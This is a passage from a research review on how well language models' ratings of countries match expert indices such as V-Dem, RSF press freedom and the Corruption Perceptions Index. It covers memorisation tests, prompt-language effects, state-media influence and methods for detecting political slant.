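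A separate experiment supports the result for DeepSeek. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI's Grok and an OpenAI model rate six political leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. They compared ratings between models (relative bias) and between leaders within one model (absolute bias). DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, significantly higher than the other three models did. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

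Chang and colleagues name two possible causes, the training text and guardrails (rules a developer imposes on a model's answers). When DeepSeek rated Xi, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, but its final answers did not mention them. This suggests guardrails are at least part of the cause. In the press freedom study, the models replied with a single letter, so there is no written reasoning to check for similar evidence.

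A model's relative bias also depends on which models it is compared with. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) tested models on eight functions of the United Nations Security Council. In six of them, every model picked China as the more uncooperative country more often than an unbiased baseline would imply. If most models are biased against China, a neutral model would look favourable to it by comparison. The comparison with RSF avoids this problem because DeepSeek's score for China is well above the experts' score, not just above other models' scores.

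### Corruption

No one seems to have published a test of language models' country ratings against the CPI or against Control of Corruption, a similar World Bank indicator. V-Dem asks experts about corruption, including embezzlement by members of the executive, but Weidmann and colleagues gave the models only the questions behind V-Dem's democracy indices, and Denney and DiGiuseppe used the same set. None of these questions is directly about corruption. The closest are whether public administration is rigorous and impartial, and whether public spending favours particular groups.

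Other work covers corruption without testing ratings. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts graded chatbots' descriptions of conditions in 15 countries, including corruption. The grades measure the quality of the descriptions, and a chatbot could describe a country's scandals accurately but still rate the country inaccurately. For the World Bank's *Corruption according to AI*, a writer asked an OpenAI chatbot in December 2022 whether corruption was getting better or worse worldwide, and the chatbot cited the CPI in its answer. A model that has learned the index may repeat the index's scores when asked for a rating.

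A model's agreement with the CPI could also reflect countries' wealth rather than knowledge of corruption. Rich countries mostly score well on the CPI, and models tend to rate rich places highly on any question. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) had several models rate locations on sensitive subjective topics, including how likeable the residents are. The ratings rose with socioeconomic conditions, measured by infant mortality. Kerche, Zook and Graham likewise found that ChatGPT systematically favours wealthier, Western regions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*. A model with this bias would produce ratings that correlate with the CPI even if it had no knowledge of corruption. A sound test would therefore report agreement after accounting for income, and look separately at poor countries with relatively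 good CPI scores, such as Bhutan and Rwanda.

Question wording matters more for the CPI than for the other indices because the CPI measures perceptions. "How corrupt is this country's public sector?" and "How corrupt do experts and businesspeople consider this country's public sector to be?" can have different answers, so a researcher should ask both, in separate conversations. If the answers to the second question match the CPI much better, the model distinguishes a country's reputation from its own estimate, and its lower agreement on the first question does not show a lack of knowledge. If the two sets of answers are identical, the model probably bases both on reputation alone.

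A researcher could also avoid the CPI's conversion of scales by using its sources directly. The Bertelsmann Stiftung publishes its experts' scores for each of its questions, including the two on corruption, so a model could answer the same questions on the same scale from 1 to 10. This would remove the doubt about scoring that affects the press freedom results. A prompt about 2024 alone would not match all of the source ratings, because the source description for Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2024* (2025) lists some from 2023 and others from 2024.

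Control of Corruption would be a weak second benchmark, because matching both it and the CPI would show only that a model reproduces what experts, firms and households believe, not whether those beliefs are right. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe it as one of six indicators that combine 35 existing sources on perceptions of governance.

Testing whether a model's ratings track corruption itself requires evidence other than opinion, such as audits. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) builds an index of corruption in Brazilian municipalities from government auditors' reports. Where human coders closely agreed on how much corruption the reports described, the index explained about 72% of the variation in their counts. Researchers could ask a model to rate the same municipalities from memory and compare its ratings with the audits. Most of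 the towns are probably too obscure for a model to know much about, so the test would work best for larger ones that the national press covers. It could show whether the model's ratings of those towns follow what the auditors found or only how rich each town is and how often its scandals made the news.

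## Whether a model is judging a country or remembering its score

A model's rating may match an expert index because the model drew on what it learned about a country's courts, elections and newspapers, or because it repeated a score from its training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of benchmark scores in training data. A model that only repeats scores is no help with a country or year that the index has not covered, which is where its ratings would be most useful.

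Overall scores are widely reported. Pew Research Center (2026) told general readers that V-Dem had given the United States a score of 0.57, the country's lowest since 1965. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reported the country's fall in rank from 20th to 51st. Scores for single V-Dem indicators, such as academic freedom, probably appear mostly in data files, so a model is less likely to have learned a country's exact score on one of them.

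Language models can memorise published figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could state past US unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and some stock index levels exactly. They found no such recall for dates after October 2023, when its training data ended. They also prove that a model's answers about a period covered by its training data cannot establish skill, because memory could have produced the same answers. A useful test therefore needs cases where a remembered score and a fresh judgement would differ.

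### Using scores released after training

The simplest precaution is to use an edition of the index that came out after the model's training data ended. Weidmann and colleagues chose version 14 of V-Dem for this reason, and write that it "rules out contamination" with the actual data. That is true of the 2023 scores, but both models could still have learned the 2022 scores from the previous edition. Repeating those scores would have matched about 90% of the 2023 codes.

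An early training cutoff also deprives the model of evidence. GPT-4o had to rate countries for 2023 without information on that year's last months, although V-Dem scores describe a country's situation on December 31. Ideally, the training data would end after the year was over but before the scores came out, a window of only a few months.

Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting ratings before the index appears. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) records models' estimates of American economic statistics before their official release. For a country index, the model could even search the web for recent events, since the new score would not yet be online. However, it could also find last year's score.

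Telling a model to ignore later information does not reliably stop it from using that information. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010, it correctly judged whether quarterly economic growth exceeded 2.5% in 97.6% of cases before that date and 98.0% after it. Its accuracy for quarters after its real training cutoff was 40%. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compared economic forecasts that models made under real and false dates. For May 2021, every model forecast higher growth under the real date, although the written answers seldom mentioned later information. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to check whether it used information it was told to ignore.

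A developer's account of its training data may also fail to show whether a model is remembering a country's score. TypeSafe's chief executive says the company trained JEV only on synthetic data, but Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that text written by another model can carry what that model learned, possibly including benchmark scores.

### Scoring only the codes that changed

Denney and DiGiuseppe also scored their models separately on the 877 V-Dem codes that changed between 2022 and 2023. A model that repeated the 2022 codes would get all of these wrong. The table also includes each model's result on the unchanged codes, calculated from their figures.

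| Model | All codes matched | Unchanged codes matched (calculated) | Changed codes matched | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 54% | 56% | 36% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 53% | 38% | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 53% | 35% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 36% | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 48% | 29% | 19 |

All five models do worse on the changed codes, and the gap gives a rough limit on how often they repeat the old codes. Suppose a model repeats the old code in a share q of all cases and gets a share h of the remaining cases right. Repeated answers are correct for unchanged codes and wrong for changed ones, so the model gets q + (1 − q)h of the unchanged codes right and (1 − q)h of the changed ones. The gap is q. By this calculation, GPT-4o repeated about 14% of the old codes and Llama about 19%.

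The true shares are probably lower, because the calculation assumes that changed codes are no harder to judge than unchanged ones. A whole-number code changes when V-Dem's estimate crosses the boundary between two levels, so many changed cases lie close to a boundary, where a small error can produce the wrong level. Even a model that had never seen V-Dem would do worse on them.

A small error near a boundary between levels also tends to produce the old code, so counting how often a model gave the old code would not remove this difficulty. It would be fairer to compare changed codes with unchanged codes that lie equally close to a boundary. If a model picked the neighbouring level much more often when that level was last year's code, memory would be the likely reason. Neither V-Dem study reports this comparison.

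JEV, Luna and Qwen finished training after V-Dem published the 2023 codes, so they could have learned them. Recall would have helped most on the changed cases, but in the table these models matched 35% to 38% of those cases, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, which could not have seen the codes. This is fairly good evidence that they were not recalling version 14 on a large scale. Some recall remains possible, particularly if a newer model was otherwise slightly worse than GPT-4o at judging countries.

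Weidmann and colleagues also looked at the changed codes and found that averaging GPT-4o's and Llama's ratings still brought them closer to V-Dem's. But they measured the average difference from the experts' ratings, which can be small even if a model misses most of the changes.

### Comparing changes over time

With a longer series of ratings, researchers can test whether a model's ratings rise and fall with the index. Songhori did this on a small scale in July 2026, using scores that four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B) gave twelve countries for state power and civil society, decade by decade. The two scales come from *The Narrow Corridor*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as depending on a balance between the power of the state and that of society. Songhori picked the countries to cover the types of state in the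 book. The exercise took about 1,600 requests and cost roughly $15.

The comparison with V-Dem uses only Claude's scores. Songhori took V-Dem's civil society index for the middle year of each decade and calculated one Spearman correlation for the scores and another for their changes from one decade to the next.

| Country | Decades compared | Correlation of levels | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
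| China | 14 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| France | 24 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Zambia | 6 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Chile | 21 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Somalia | 6 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Colombia | 20 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| DR Congo | 6 | 0.46 | −0.30 |
| Iran | 14 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| India | 8 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| United States | 24 | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| Lebanon | 8 | −0.20 | 0.24 |

Agreement falls steeply for France, Chile and the United Kingdom when the comparison uses changes in scores instead of their levels. Songhori considers changes the better measure of agreement, but the correlation is higher for changes in six of the twelve countries, and the average falls only from 0.49 to 0.36. Several of these figures mean little on their own. With six pairs of random numbers, a Spearman correlation of at least 0.83 in either direction occurs about 6% of the time, so even Zambia's 0.79 could be chance.

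Low agreement on changes is also evidence against exact recall. A model that reproduced V-Dem's series from memory would match its changes as well as its levels, and the correlations in both columns would be close to 1. Claude evidently did not do this, but the study asked a broader question on a different scale, which was unlikely to prompt it to repeat memorized scores. Claude may still have learned the rough course of each country's history from writing that drew on V-Dem or similar indices.

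The result can't show that Claude judged the changes badly either. Subtracting one decade's score from the next removes the shared trend but keeps the errors in both scores. Many of the decades fall before 1900, when V-Dem usually has only one expert per country. Songhori's method also shows the model its earlier scores, which discourages large changes. Songhori describes the agreement as consistency with expert opinion, not proof of accuracy, because V-Dem is almost certainly in the models' training data.

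### Asking for the published score

A researcher can also test recall directly. In one conversation, the researcher asks the model to rate a country without mentioning the index. In another, the researcher asks for the score the index published. Comparing both answers with the actual score shows whether the model can reproduce the published score and whether its own rating matches it.

Exact matches are the clearest sign of memory. If a model only estimated CPI scores, and its errors were normally distributed around the true score with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would give the exact whole number about 8% of the time. Estimation could not plausibly explain a model giving 60% of the scores exactly.

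The nearest published evidence is *Simulating Tabular Datasets through LLMs to Rapidly Explore Hypotheses about Real-World Entities* (Zabaleta and Lehman, 2024). Zabaleta and Lehman asked three models for the 2022 scores of a sample of 50 countries on V-Dem's Egalitarian Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. On average, GPT-4o-mini missed the actual score by 0.12, the smaller version of Llama 3 by 0.13 and the larger one by 0.19. These models were clearly not reciting the index for most countries, but the prompt asked for a best guess, and newer models may remember more.

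Cases where the model misremembers a score are also useful. Suppose the index gives a country 60, but the model says that the published score is 45. If the model then rates the country 46, that rating may come from the false memory, whereas a rating of 59 must come from something else. The result for one country could be a coincidence, so the researcher would check whether the model's ratings are generally closer to the remembered scores or to the published ones.

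A model's own rating of a country can match the score it reports as published even if it doesn't remember that score. It may have invented the "published" score by judging the country, in which case both numbers came from the same judgement. Memory would be a more convincing explanation for the match if the model recalled the exact scores of many other countries.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a related test for economic forecasts. The test prompts the model only for the direction in which a figure moved, then uses a regression to check whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where recall is more likely. For an index, the test would check whether a model's ratings follow changes better in countries for which it can identify whether the published score rose or fell. But a model probably recalls more about countries with heavy press coverage, and it should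 judge those countries better even without recalling their scores.

A model may have memorized a score even if it fails a recall test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat successful recall as a minimum measure of what a model remembers, because a different prompt might bring out more. Memory may also influence ratings that agree poorly with an index. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident but wrong recall was the main source of disagreement between models' forecasts and prediction markets, and did more harm than having no memory. A model that confuses two indices, or an old edition with a new one, could likewise give a worse rating than one that had never seen either.

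Researchers can also look for odd features of a dataset that a memorising model would copy. Denney and DiGiuseppe had JEV classify terrorist attacks from short descriptions. The database's human coders had marked the type of attack as "unknown" in 11% of cases, but JEV did so in only 0.17%. A model reproducing the codes from memory would have used "unknown" far more often, but Denney and DiGiuseppe call this weak evidence against memorisation because JEV could still have memorised some of the codes.

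### Obscure and disguised countries

If a model agrees with an index only on countries whose scores appear often in the news, it may have memorized those scores, or its training data may have included more information about those countries. Human experts also disagree most on some of the countries that receive little coverage. Closer agreement on Denmark than on Eritrea could therefore have several causes.

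Denney and DiGiuseppe tried to isolate recall by comparing European political parties that an expert survey covered with parties it left out. The second group had no expert scores, so they checked the model JEV's placements of both groups against positions from party manifestos. The correlation was 0.62 for covered parties and 0.47 for the rest, a gap of 0.15 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.26).

Recall of the expert scores would produce this gap, but most of the parties without a score came from countries that the survey had skipped that year. A model with less information about politics in those countries would produce the same gap, and it could also have learned the manifesto positions themselves. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that the test can't distinguish recall from the effect of how well known a party is.

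Another option is to describe a country's institutions without naming it, but models are good at working out what an anonymised text describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' calls with investors after removing names, numbers, places and dates. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. From one transcript full of generic business language, it identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018. A description of a country's coups, courts and elections would probably be easier to recognise. Even if the model couldn't name the country, it might associate the description with a type of country and the scores such countries usually get.

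Changing the facts about a country would be a stronger test. Songhori suggests altering a country's history but does not try it. For example, a researcher could write two descriptions of the same country that differ only in whether the government obeys a court ruling against it. A model that judges the description should rate judicial independence lower if the government ignores the ruling, while a model that recognises the country and repeats its score will rate both the same. Passing would show that a model can judge from a written account, but not that it does so when a prompt contains only a country's name and a year.

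### The United States in 2025 as a test case

The United States' old and new scores are unusually easy to tell apart because the fall between them was so large. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, the country fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 (68% interval 0.51 to 0.62) for 2025. The fall of 0.18 was about three times the next largest that year. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 were further below the previous year's score.

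No one seems to have published a test of language models on this change. The table illustrates how different models might rate the country on V-Dem's scale for each year.

| Source of the answer | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, with training data that ended before V-Dem released the 2025 score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Memory, with the 2025 score in the training data | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.18 |
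| Up-to-date judgement, as strict as V-Dem's experts | about 0.75 | about 0.51 to 0.62 | about −0.13 to −0.24 |
| Up-to-date judgement, more lenient than the experts | 0.82 | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| Web search | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.18 |

A correct answer of 0.57 for 2025 could come from memory, judgement or web search, so it would reveal little by itself. A model that answered 0.70 might be repeating the old score, judging leniently or missing information about the later part of the year. Asking about both years in separate conversations helps, because a steady tendency to rate high largely cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. In the table, the lenient judge misses the 2025 score by 0.09, but its estimate of the fall is within 0.02.

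The best model for this test would have training data that ended after December 2025 but before V-Dem released its scores. Web search should be off, and the prompt should ask about the situation on December 31. With search on, a model could also copy the wrong number. The United States scores 0.74 for 2025 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, close to the country's old Liberal Democracy score, and Pew Research Center calls the new Liberal Democracy score of 0.57 a "democracy rating" without naming the index.

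Separate indicators would provide a better test than the overall score. V-Dem recorded large falls in oversight of the executive, legislative investigations of the executive, media freedom from government censorship, and academic and cultural freedom. Suffrage, freedom of association and the conduct of elections changed far less or not at all. Indicators about a specific election still described the 2024 vote, since V-Dem updates them only in election years. A model that assessed the evidence should produce much the same pattern, while one that had learned only that democracy had declined overall might lower every rating.

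One country is too few for a general conclusion, and American politics receives far more coverage than most countries' politics. The researcher should add other countries whose scores moved in the same year. Scores fell markedly in Georgia and Moldova and rose in Mauritius, South Korea and Sri Lanka. The countries that improved are essential because a model that predicted a decline everywhere would get the American fall right without judging the United States.

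## Prompt language, framing and political slant

If a model rates a country using what it has learned about that country, the rating should stay much the same when the user asks in another language or claims to work for the government. Studies have found that prompt language clearly changes what models write about governments. Prompt language seems to change numeric country scores less, but only one small experiment has tested this. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models' country ratings lean left or right.

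### Changing one thing at a time

A sensitivity test keeps the country, year, question and scale fixed and changes one feature of the prompt:

- the language, for example from English to the country's main language;
- the wording, from "How independent are the courts?" to "How badly has the government undermined the courts?";
- what the user claims to be, such as a government official or an opposition journalist;
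- the persona, meaning an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person.

The effect of a persona on ratings is harder to interpret than the effects of the other prompt changes. A model told to answer as a government supporter may give a higher rating simply because it is following the instruction, whereas a remark about the user's job contains no such instruction.

The researcher then compares the shift with the variation between repeated runs. Suppose a model rates an invented Arabic-speaking country 20 times in each language on a 0–4 indicator. The ratings average 1.6 in English and 1.9 in Arabic, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The standard error of the shift is √(0.5²/20 + 0.5²/20) = 0.16, so the shift of 0.3 is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. With 100 runs in each language, the standard error would be 0.07 and the same shift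 would be well above that threshold.

At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly identical replies to a repeated prompt, so almost any shift in its rating after translation would exceed the variation between replies. A better baseline is how far the rating moves when the researcher rewords the English prompt without changing its meaning. If rewording moves the rating by 0.2 and translation moves it by 0.3, translation has had little extra effect.

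Translation can also change the scale. If the Arabic phrase for "mostly respected" describes a lower standard than the English one, the model will rate every country higher in Arabic. The researcher should have the model rate other countries with the same translated prompt and subtract their average shift. If their ratings rise by an average of 0.2, only 0.1 of the original 0.3 is specific to the Arabic-speaking country.

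Comparing a model's ratings across prompt languages doesn't require a benchmark, because the expert score is the same in every language and cancels out. A shift in the ratings shows that the model is inconsistent, even if the expert index is wrong, but it doesn't show which rating is closer to the truth.

### Country scores from translated prompts

Songhori repeated part of the decade-by-decade scoring of state power and civil society for five countries (France, China, Chile, Lebanon and Iran) with prompts in each country's main language. Averaged over four models, a country's position typically moved by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the 0–10 scales. Iran's moved the most, by 0.53. The ups and downs fell in much the same decades in both languages, with a rank correlation between the changes of at least 0.86 for every country on both scales.

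Half a point out of ten equals 0.2 levels on a 0–4 scale, a little less than GPT-4o's average difference of 0.28 from V-Dem's experts. But Songhori compared the shifts with the spread between models, not with repeated runs of the same prompt, so the shifts may be partly random. Averaging the four models could also have hidden larger shifts in opposite directions.

The published figures measure distance but not direction, so they don't show whether the Persian prompts made Iranian civil society look stronger or weaker. A test for pro-government slant would need that information.

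Songhori's design also held the scores steady, because it used a fixed rubric describing each band of the scale and gave the models their own scores for earlier decades. The models often wrote their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language, so they may have drawn on much the same knowledge each time. Songhori therefore treats the shifts as a lower bound on the effect of language.

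### Written answers and ratings of leaders

Language has a larger effect on written answers. In *Red AI?*, Zhou and Zhang (2023) put 533 questions about political problems in the United States and China to GPT-3.5, in both English and simplified Chinese. The two answers were consistent in content for 72.6% of the questions about China, compared with 85.3% for a set of questions about natural science. In 58 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about China, the Chinese answer portrayed the country more favorably. For example, when asked whether children registered as rural residents can attend public schools in Chinese cities, the model answered yes in Chinese, but in English it answered that the registration system excludes them.

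Zhou and Zhang also scored the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Answers about China averaged −0.16 in Chinese and −0.56 in English, while answers about the United States averaged −0.32 in Chinese and −0.33 in English. The language therefore made a difference only for China, although Zhou and Zhang concluded that the model was more tolerant of "its own" country in each language.

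Newer models show a similar pattern. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave each of four models 36,000 writing tasks, such as a letter or report on one of 60 political issues. On issues concerning China, 10.9% of DeepSeek's English texts and 30.2% of its Chinese texts were entirely positive. For Llama, the shares were 7.0% in English and 16.7% in Chinese. Overall, switching the language changed the mix of positive and negative texts slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did.

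According to *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, all the models tested refused political questions more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese models and others was larger than the difference between languages. In a rating study, refusals could leave ratings missing for the countries where slant is most likely, so researchers should report missing answers separately for each language.

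Ratings of political leaders are closer to country ratings because the answers are converted to numbers. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. The questions came from opinion surveys and included whether the leader can get things done. The models chose from four answers, which the team converted to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). They grouped the leaders as authoritarian or democratic using V-Dem's classification of political systems.

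The table shows how much each model's average rating changed from English to Mandarin, calculated from the published averages. A negative number in the last column means democratic leaders' advantage shrank.

| Model | Authoritarian leaders | Democratic leaders | Lead of democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.19 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
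| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Grok 3 Beta | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.13 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.17 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Ministral-8B | +0.48 | +0.34 | −0.15 |
| Average | +0.17 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that models are more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. All eight models showed this rise, but on average more than half of it also applied to democratic leaders. That part may come from translation or from a general tendency to give higher ratings in Mandarin. The remaining 0.06 equals 0.3 points on a 0–10 scale, about the size of Songhori's shifts. Claude and Grok refused many questions, so their figures are less reliable. The team asked each question only once per language, though averaging over many questions and leaders removes much of the random variation.

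A model's rating of a leader also measures something different from an expert index. A model can agree that an autocrat is able to get things done, which may well be true, and still rate the country's elections and courts as harshly as V-Dem does.

### State media as a possible cause

One explanation for these differences is that governments shape the text from which models learn. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, links low media freedom to pro-government answers in local languages. It reports that 75.3% of Chinese-language results had a stronger pro-regime message than the English ones, a figure it associates with "China's LLMs".

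Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5, an American model, the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, translated into one language and unlabelled. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, so prompting in Chinese did not make the model more positive about everything.

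Waight and colleagues then looked for the cause in a large public collection of training text. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions.

They also gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on such material. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model went from answering that China is an autocracy to answering that it is a democracy. This is good evidence that state media can cause a pro-government slant, though commercial developers train their models differently.

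The team tested whether the pattern extends beyond China by comparing answers in English and the local language for 37 countries where at least 70% of the language's speakers live. Language models judged which answer was more favourable to the government. The local-language answer tended to be more favourable in countries with low scores on RSF's press freedom index. This result held with other measures of media freedom, and with Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. Messing, one of the team, repeated the test with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government slant across 38 countries.

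These results show how often one answer is more favourable, but not by how much. Suppose the favourability that judges see in the answers has a standard deviation of s in each language, and switching to Chinese raises the average by d. The chance that the Chinese answer wins is F(d/(s√2)), where F is the cumulative normal distribution, as in V-Dem's measurement model. A win rate of 75.3% then means that d is about 0.97 × s. If s were 0.2 levels on a 0–4 scale, the shift would be about 0.2 levels, so a high win rate is compatible with a small change in a numeric rating.

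A pro-government shift could improve agreement with an index by offsetting an opposite error. If a model rates an authoritarian country half a level too harshly in English, the influence of state media in the local language may raise the rating to the experts' level. Researchers should therefore report ratings in both languages instead of choosing the language with the closer match.

Web search gives state media another way to affect ratings. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of AI systems' news citations when the prompt was in the country's own language and 6.0% when it was in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that answers in different languages diverged especially when systems retrieved state media aimed at foreign audiences. Ratings that are stable across languages when a model answers from memory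 may therefore become less stable when it uses search.

### Why a number on a described scale may move less

In a written answer, the model can choose which facts to mention and how critical to sound. When the prompt describes each V-Dem rating level, the model picks one of a few descriptions. If a country's leaders order political killings, a more sympathetic tone does not change which description fits. Approval of a leader is not defined this way, so the model's general attitude influences the answer more.

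Coarse scales can also hide a shift, because a model's most likely level may be the same in both languages even when its probabilities differ. Researchers who can see the probabilities should therefore use the probability-weighted mean in any sensitivity test.

The language of a prompt can affect a model's answer even when the answer is a number. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish–Kurdish one. Its estimates were 27% lower (plus or minus 11 percentage points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the group attacked. A death toll has no worded levels or upper limit to keep the answer in a narrow range.

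Zhou and Zhang found GPT-3.5 less consistent between languages on factual questions, such as the level of income inequality, than on questions of opinion, so asking for facts is not always safer than asking for opinions. Conflicting facts accounted for 40 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about China. If a model draws on different facts in each language, it will give different ratings even when it applies a good rubric correctly.

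The rubric explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies used different models, countries and languages, and Songhori's models also had their earlier scores in context. A direct test would give one model the same countries in the same two languages and ask, in separate conversations, for a written assessment, a 0–10 score with no descriptions of the levels, and a rating on V-Dem's worded levels. If the rubric stabilises the answers, ratings on the worded levels should shift least between languages, relative to the variation between repeated runs.

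### Three meanings of slant

Researchers use words like "bias" and "slant" for at least three different things, and each needs its own test.

A model is uniformly harsh or lenient when it rates nearly all countries lower or higher than the experts do, as GPT-4o and Llama do on V-Dem's indicators. The mean signed difference and the share of countries that the model underrates both measure this tendency. Such a tendency does not imply a political preference. Other research has found mostly left-of-centre preferences in language models, but Weidmann and colleagues treat these as separate from the pessimism and optimism they observed.

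A model might also favour a type of regime, such as monarchies over one-party states, or democracies over autocracies in general. Testing this means comparing signed differences between groups of countries. Left–right slant means that a model rates a country more favourably when the left governs it, or when the right does, although its institutions are equally free. (Home bias, which concerns a single country, is different from all three.)

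The usual test for left–right slant is a regression that holds the benchmark score fixed:

M = a + b × B + c × L + error

where

- M is the model's rating of a country and B is its benchmark score;
- L is 1 if the left governs the country and 0 if the right does;
- a and b are the intercept and slope that link the model's ratings to the benchmark;
- c is how much higher the model rates left-governed countries than right-governed ones with the same benchmark score.

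The researcher could replace L with a finer measure of the governing party's ideology, such as the scores in V-Party, a dataset of expert ratings of political parties. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four models to rate how neutrally online encyclopedia articles portrayed politicians, on a scale from −2 to 2, and related these ratings to nine V-Party ideology scores. A similar analysis could use ratings of countries instead of articles.

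Random error in the benchmark can make an unslanted model look slanted. If a fifth of the variation in benchmark scores within each group is error, the regression gives b = 0.8 instead of 1, and c includes a fifth of any true difference between the groups. If left-governed countries are truly 5 points freer on average, c will be 0.2 × 5 = 1 point even though the model has no slant. If the groups are instead democracies and autocracies that are truly 40 points apart on average, the model will appear to favour democracies by 8 points.

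Comparing the groups' average signed differences avoids this problem but can make a compressed scale look like political bias. If a model shrinks each 10-point gap on the index to 8 points, it would appear to favour autocracies by 8 points when the groups are 40 points apart. A regime-type test is therefore more convincing when it compares countries with similar levels of freedom, such as monarchies and one-party states that all have low scores on two separate indices.

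The strongest test for left–right slant follows countries where left and right alternate in power. It compares the signed difference between model and expert ratings under one government with the difference under the next, which removes the effect of anything constant about the country. The test needs many changes of government in both directions, because both sets of ratings may lag behind a change in any one country.

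### What tests of authoritarian attitudes add

Another approach is to test a model's political attitudes directly. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, June 2026) introduced a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes and applied it to 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. It defined authoritarianism by three components: aggression against people the authorities condemn, submission to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. Models rated their agreement with statements from 15 psychological questionnaires, discussed the same statements in their own words, chose how to act in imagined situations, and wrote texts on political issues.

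All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less often in the realistic writing tasks. A model's country of origin did not predict its results. When models discussed the statements in their own words, the highest and lowest rates of authoritarian answers both came from Russian models, GigaChat (79%) and YandexGPT (15%).

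AuAu does not test country ratings. A model might agree that young people need strict discipline and still rate censorship in Belarus as V-Dem's experts do. Models' answers also differ greatly between questionnaires and writing tasks, so one kind of answer may not predict another. A researcher could give the same models both AuAu and V-Dem's questions and test whether the more authoritarian models rate autocracies more leniently.

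A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company adds before the user's question. In the benchmark, a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of the 17 models promote more authoritarian views. Similar instructions might also change country ratings, so a sensitivity test should include the system prompt. Results from a model tested without a system prompt may not apply to a chatbot that runs the same model with a company's instructions.

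### When the benchmark itself may lean

These tests for slant all compare the model with an index, which may itself be slanted. If a test finds a 4-point gap in favour of left-wing governments, the model may favour them by 4 points, the index may favour right-wing governments by 4, or each may contribute part of the gap. Weidmann and colleagues call the gap a "difference" rather than an error because the true value is unknown. Songhori notes that expert panels have national and ideological biases of their own, which are hard to examine.

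*Using NLP to measure democracy*, which predates today's language models, compared a combined democracy index with the scores of a program trained to predict it from news articles. The program's scores averaged 0.13 below the index under left-wing governments and 0.33 below under right-wing ones. This might mean that the index favors right-wing governments. But the paper acknowledges that right-wing government and democracy may really go together, and that the program may detect this link less well than the index does.

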